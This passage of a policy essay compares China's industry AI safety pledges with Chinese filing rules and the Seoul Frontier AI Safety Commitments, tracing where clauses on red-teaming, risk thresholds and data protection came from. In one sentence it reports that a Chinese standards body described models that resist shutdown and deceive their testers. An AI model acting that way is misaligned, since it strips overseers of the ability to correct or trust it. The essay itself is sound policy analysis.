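The case that the pledges went further than the rules rests mainly on what the companies promised to do. TC260-003 told providers to be careful, while the signatories promised to assess risks and later to prevent abuse. They promised to prevent abuse in July 2025, just after the new filing standard had left out severe risks. The pledge also covers models outside the filing system. Since the first Governance Framework had asked industry for conventions that went beyond the rules, CAICT may well have intended Commitment VI to be one.

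The counterargument is that a company can keep Commitment VI with very little effort. Its terms are undefined, so a small study of deepfake fraud would be enough, even if the company never tested whether the model could help someone grow a virus. The commitment also contains no threshold like the Shanghai laboratory's yellow and red lines, so a bad result wouldn't oblige the company to do anything specific.

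*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese labs tend to treat safety as a matter of compliance, and that regulators concentrate on content rather than catastrophic misuse or loss of control. If so, most companies will give little attention to dangers that the filing tests leave out, even if they have signed safety pledges. Z.ai's staged release is an exception, but one careful release is weak evidence of how the 22 signatories behave in general.

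The case against seems stronger. Commitment VI adds to the rules mostly because they say so little about severe risks. Compared with the vague instruction in the rules, the commitment is slightly firmer about what the companies will do but less clear about which dangers it covers.

The pledge has also fallen behind the government's thinking. Two months after the 2025 revision, TC260 made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. By September 2026, TC260 was describing models that resist shutdown and deceive their testers, and the companies had not updated their pledge to match. A signatory could still show that it takes Commitment VI seriously by publishing its tests for weapons knowledge, cyberattacks and deception, along with the results that would make it delay a release.

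## Whether the rules were the template for the pledges

For a public chatbot, most of the promises in the 2024 Commitments repeat or soften duties that companies already had. This doesn't prove that CAICT, the think tank that drafted the pledges, based them on the rules, because two documents can contain similar terms even if neither drew on the other. Showing that the rules were the template would require finding features that the pledges share with the rules but not with other likely sources.

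The answer affects how foreign readers should understand the pledges. If CAICT started from the rules, the pledges largely summarize compliance work in friendlier language. If it started from the Seoul Commitments, as Singer argues, Chinese companies were matching an international promise, and the commitments CAICT left out may show what it or the companies wouldn't accept.

### The case for the rules

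The argument that the rules were the template for the pledges has four premises: the rules came first, their content overlaps with the pledges, many signatories helped draft the standards, and no other source explains the text of the pledges better.

The Interim Measures came out 17 months before the pledges and TC260-003 ten months before, early enough for either to have been the template. But other possible sources also predate the pledges, including the Seoul Commitments, which came out seven months before them. The final version of GB/T 45654 can't have been the template because it dates from April 2025, after the pledges, though CAICT could have read the May 2024 draft.

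The pledges overlap with the AI rules, but they most closely match general laws on cybersecurity and personal information. The promises on encryption, confidentiality and emergency plans describe what a competent security department does, so someone who had never read the AI rules could have written them. The pledges omit the most distinctive parts of the AI rules, which are the political content and the pass marks.

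Many of the signatories also helped draft the standards. Counted by corporate group, nine of the 17 original signatories are on TC260's list of drafting organisations for TC260-003, and eleven are on the list for GB/T 45654 published by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China.

| Helped to draft | Original signatories |
|---|---|
| Both documents | Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, China Mobile, Huawei, iFlytek, MiniMax |
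| Only TC260-003 | SenseTime, Zhipu |
| Only GB/T 45654 | 01.AI, 360, China Telecom, DeepSeek |
| Neither | 4Paradigm, ByteDance, Megvii, Tencent |

China Media Project counted ten companies that both helped to draft GB/T 45654 and signed the pledges. That count may reflect how it treated China Telecom, which helped to draft the standard through one subsidiary and signed the pledges through another. Sangfor, which signed the pledges later, also helped to draft the standard.

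Most signatories therefore knew the rules well, but this doesn't show that they carried the rules over into the pledges. CAICT drafted the pledges, and it is on neither list. The companies may have commented on its drafts, but the published pledge doesn't mention any comments. Large Chinese AI companies also join many official projects, so considerable overlap between the lists is likely whatever CAICT used as its model.

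Zhipu had also signed the Seoul Commitments in May 2024, and Singer reports that their creators approached Chinese companies before the Seoul summit. Other signatories of the Chinese pledges may therefore have known roughly what the Seoul Commitments included.

CAICT belongs to the industry ministry, not to the regulator behind TC260-003, which makes that document a less natural model for the pledges. But this matters little, because the ministry co-issued the Interim Measures and CAICT knew the filing system well. TC260's first Governance Framework asked industry associations for conventions stricter than the law, which may even have prompted the pledges, but that request didn't supply their wording.

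### What the Seoul Commitments contain

The argument therefore depends on whether another source explains the text of the pledges better than the rules do. The main candidate is the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, published on 21 May 2024. AGORA has a full copy. The 16 original signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Zhipu. The commitments cover only frontier AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

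The preamble lists eight practices. The companies promise to red-team their models for "severe and novel threats", work toward sharing information, protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders, and reward outsiders for finding and reporting flaws. They also promise to help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, report their models' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses, prioritise research on risks to society, and develop AI that helps with "the world's greatest challenges".

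The main text is more demanding. Each company must assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It must set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless it reduced them, explain how it will keep risks below those thresholds, and publish a safety framework covering these steps. If it can't keep the risks below its thresholds, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

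Suppose a company decides that a model must never give a novice substantial help with making a biological weapon. Tests show that its new model does, and neither further training nor restricted access solves the problem. The Seoul Commitments would require the company to stop, while the 2024 Commitments would only require it to follow its own risk procedures, which could allow a release.

### Singer's argument for Seoul

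Singer points out that both sets of commitments promise red-teaming, transparency about capabilities and limitations, and an internal organisation responsible for safety. Both also call for research on the risks of large models and for AI that helps solve global problems. The wording is similar and sometimes identical, which Singer considers good reason to believe that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese ones.

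Singer also argues that China often launches a domestic project in the Party's own vocabulary before it accepts a similar international one, because ideas need Chinese origins to stay legitimate at home. For example, China launched its Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles announced by Xi Jinping, two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first international AI safety summit in November 2023.

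The preamble to the pledges warns of "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges". CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on managing AI risks published in the same month as the pledges, attributes almost the same phrase to the Global AI Governance Initiative. The Chinese texts of the initiative and the 2025 version of the pledges both contain the words 难以预知的各种风险 ("all kinds of unpredictable risks"). This is probably the clearest borrowing in the pledges, and it comes from neither the filing rules nor Seoul.

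Later events only partly support the pattern. MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul Commitments in February 2025, six weeks after the Chinese pledges came out, according to MLex (2025). But no other Chinese company had followed them by September 2025, when CAICT counted only 20 Seoul signatories. The other two newcomers were Nvidia and the US company Magic.

The similar wording is weaker evidence than it seems. Singer writes that both texts include a promise of red-teaming to identify severe threats, but AGORA's English text of the Chinese pledges doesn't mention severe threats. The two English texts share terms and short phrases but no complete sentence.

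Translation also makes the pledge and the Seoul commitments look more alike. The pledge's English version uses the Seoul word "capabilities", where the 2025 Chinese text has "functions". TC260-003 already required services to disclose their limitations and suitable uses, so the pledge's promise to disclose such information could have come from either source. The pledge refers to models, as the Seoul commitments do, while TC260-003 refers to services, but that is a small difference.

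Some of the wording also predates the Seoul commitments. In July 2023, US companies made similar promises in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), including red-teaming, reports on capabilities and limitations, and AI that addresses "society's greatest challenges". The Seoul preamble repeats most of that list but refers to the world's challenges, so the Chinese pledge, which refers to challenges "faced by society", is slightly closer to the American version. CAICT knew both the American and Seoul documents, since it describes them in its December 2024 report. The shared wording may therefore point to Western pledges in general rather than to the Seoul commitments.

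### Features found in only one source

The table compares the 2024 Commitments with the two main candidates. "Chinese rules" here includes the general laws on networks and data.

| Feature | 2024 Commitments | Chinese rules | Seoul Commitments | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Yes | No | Yes | Seoul or another Western pledge |
| Research on risks, and AI that helps with society's problems | Yes | No | Yes | Seoul or another Western pledge |
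| Tests when a model changes | Before any update | After important updates | Updates not mentioned | The rules |
| Confidentiality of customers' data | Yes | Yes | No | The rules |
| Regular penetration tests | Yes | Not by name | No | Ordinary cybersecurity practice |
| Search for poisoned data | Yes | No | No | Another source |
| Safety measures for open releases | Yes | No | No | Another source |
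| Agents and embodied AI | Yes | No | No | Another source |
| Risk thresholds, and a promise to stop | No | No | Yes | Not a straight copy of Seoul |
| Political content and pass marks | No | Yes | No | Not a straight copy of the rules |
| Labels for AI-generated content | No | Yes | Yes | The drafters left out material from any source they used |

The pledges include red-teaming, which TC260-003 doesn't require. This is good evidence that the rules weren't the only template. It is weaker evidence that the Seoul commitments were one, because red-teaming was already a common idea by late 2024. CAICT recommends red-teaming in its December report, which also describes a Singaporean testing toolkit that includes it.

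The word "frontier" is a weaker link between the Chinese pledge and the Seoul Commitments than it seems, because it refers to the most capable general-purpose models in the Seoul text and to new fields of application, such as agents and robots, in the Chinese one. A company could study a simple warehouse robot under the Chinese pledge even if the robot's software were far too limited to count as frontier AI under the Seoul definition.

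The promises on data differ more clearly from the Seoul commitments, under which companies protect their own unreleased model weights. The Chinese pledge covers customers' business secrets, private information and uploaded files, and doesn't mention stolen weights. The 2025 Chinese text, published by CnAISDA, calls the uploaded files a "knowledge base" (知识库), the usual term for documents that a business connects to an AI assistant. This promise was probably written for companies that sell such assistants to banks, hospitals or government offices.

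Penetration testing also fits this background, but companies everywhere do it. Its inclusion suggests that people with cybersecurity experience helped shape the text, but it is weak evidence of which country's rules they were reading.

### Why the missing parts prove less

Both the Chinese rules and the Seoul Commitments cover the labelling of AI-generated content, but the pledge does not. If CAICT worked from either source, it left that provision out. The pledge could therefore still have drawn on the Seoul Commitments despite having no thresholds, or on the Chinese rules despite having no political content.

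CAICT knew about the thresholds, because its December report describes the Seoul signatories' promises to set them and to pause development and deployment if the risks became too great. The report also advises companies to postpone or cancel deployment when they can't quickly reduce a serious risk. CAICT gave this advice in the same month as the pledges but didn't ask companies to promise to follow it.

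Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive when the government wanted to encourage AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. The companies may also have had no thresholds ready. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published policies on severe risks, none of them Chinese. The Future of Life Institute, however, credits Zhipu, now Z.ai, with a published framework that the company is still putting into practice, so the two organisations seem to apply different standards.

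The promise to set "realistic" risk baselines may be a weakened version of Seoul's thresholds. It has a similar place in the text, as a limit that each company sets for itself, but there is no consequence for crossing it. However, "baseline" is also an ordinary term in Chinese security standards, and the introduction to GB/T 45654 uses it, so the wording alone doesn't show where the promise came from.

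The rest of each document is more informative than the parts the pledges omit. Apart from its political content and pass marks, TC260-003 has long chapters on data sources, copyright, consent, annotators, complaints and the protection of minors, and very little of this is in the pledges. Apart from its thresholds, the Seoul text has eight practices in its preamble, and four of them appear in the Chinese pledges in some form: red-teaming, disclosure of capabilities and limitations, research on risks, and AI for society's problems. The Seoul text also includes risk assessment throughout a model's life and clear internal responsibility, and both are in the Chinese text. It is therefore a better match than TC260-003, though far from a complete one.

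### Foreign headings and domestic practice

A third possibility is that CAICT took some headings from foreign pledges and filled them with practices that Chinese companies already had. This would explain why the pledges combine red-teaming and frontier research with encryption, access controls and emergency plans. It also fits CAICT's statement that its December report combines international experience with Chinese industry practice.

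CAICT's report contains several of the pledge's features that neither the rules nor Seoul can explain. It advises companies to check for poisoned datasets, warns that flaws in open-source models can spread quickly across borders, and mentions that safety work is lagging in agents and embodied AI. It also recommends a dedicated risk team under a senior leader and emergency plans for AI systems. A company that followed this advice would be keeping much of the pledge.

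Some of the headings seem to be CAICT's own. The report divides the technical risks of AI into data, models, software and infrastructure, and Commitments II to IV cover models, data and infrastructure (both software and hardware). Seoul isn't organised this way, and the main technical chapters of TC260-003 cover training data, models and a broad group of "safety measures". CAICT says its approach builds on a white paper it published in 2021, whose principles included reliability, transparency, privacy and clear responsibility, so parts of its thinking predate both the Interim Measures and Seoul.

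The report doesn't show how the pledges were drafted. CAICT may have written it after the pledges or alongside them, and may have taken some of its advice from the same foreign documents. But the similarities suggest that CAICT's own earlier work is a possible template, along with the rules and the Seoul commitments.

CAICT's follow-up supports the same conclusion. Concordia AI reports that CAICT asked the signatories to describe their safety teams and evaluation datasets by 15 March 2025. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risks, and referred to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which are those companies' policies on severe risks. CAICT apparently turned to foreign examples in areas where Chinese companies had little established practice.

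The examples companies later gave, mostly of compliance and conventional cybersecurity, also fit this explanation. But they are weak evidence, because companies asked to show progress within months would probably start with what they already do, wherever the pledge came from.

### The 2025 revision as a test

The July 2025 revision of the pledges includes neither the backdoor checks nor the optional bank of risky prompts that GB/T 45654 had introduced in April. If CAICT had used the filing rules as its template, one might expect the revision to reflect these changes.

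TC260 uploaded the final standard to its website only on 30 June, less than four weeks before CAICT released the revision, so CAICT may not have had time to use it. But the draft had been public for more than a year, and eleven of the original signatories had helped to draft the standard and could have suggested additions.

CAICT instead added promises on international cooperation, public education and the abuse of AI in frontier fields. It also promised to share experience of managing risks, which brings its text somewhat closer to the Seoul text, which calls for companies to work toward sharing information. But CAICT didn't add thresholds or a promise to stop. The revision is therefore evidence against the rules being a continuing template, but it doesn't show that CAICT was gradually adopting the Seoul text.

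### What would settle the question

CAICT probably didn't adapt the rules clause by clause to write the pledges. The rules influenced the pledges indirectly, because years of regulation had shaped the security practices that CAICT and the companies knew. The red-teaming and research promises more likely came from the Western pledges, while CAICT's own work may explain much of the structure. The evidence that TC260-003 wasn't the template is fairly strong, but it is much less clear how much CAICT drew on each of the Seoul commitments, the White House commitments and its own reports.

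The best evidence would be drafts of the pledges from before 24 December 2024, when the alliance published them. An early draft with pass marks or a list of prohibited content would suggest that the pledges started from the rules. A draft with thresholds (阈值) that an editor later changed to baselines would suggest that they started from the Seoul commitments. Written comments from the companies could show who asked for that change, and a table comparing foreign commitments, if CAICT made one, would show which commitments it had looked at.

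Interviews could fill some of the gaps. CAICT's drafters could explain who proposed red-teaming and why they left out labelling. Zhipu's staff would be especially useful to interview, because Zhipu was the only Chinese company to have signed the Seoul Commitments before the Chinese pledges came out. The British and South Korean organisers could say which Chinese companies they approached before the summit and what reasons any of them gave for not signing. If several companies objected to the thresholds, CAICT would have had a clear reason to write a version without them.

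Documents from the time may be more reliable than what people say now. CAICT has a reason to stress the pledge's Chinese origins to officials in Beijing and its similarity to international commitments when it speaks to foreign visitors.
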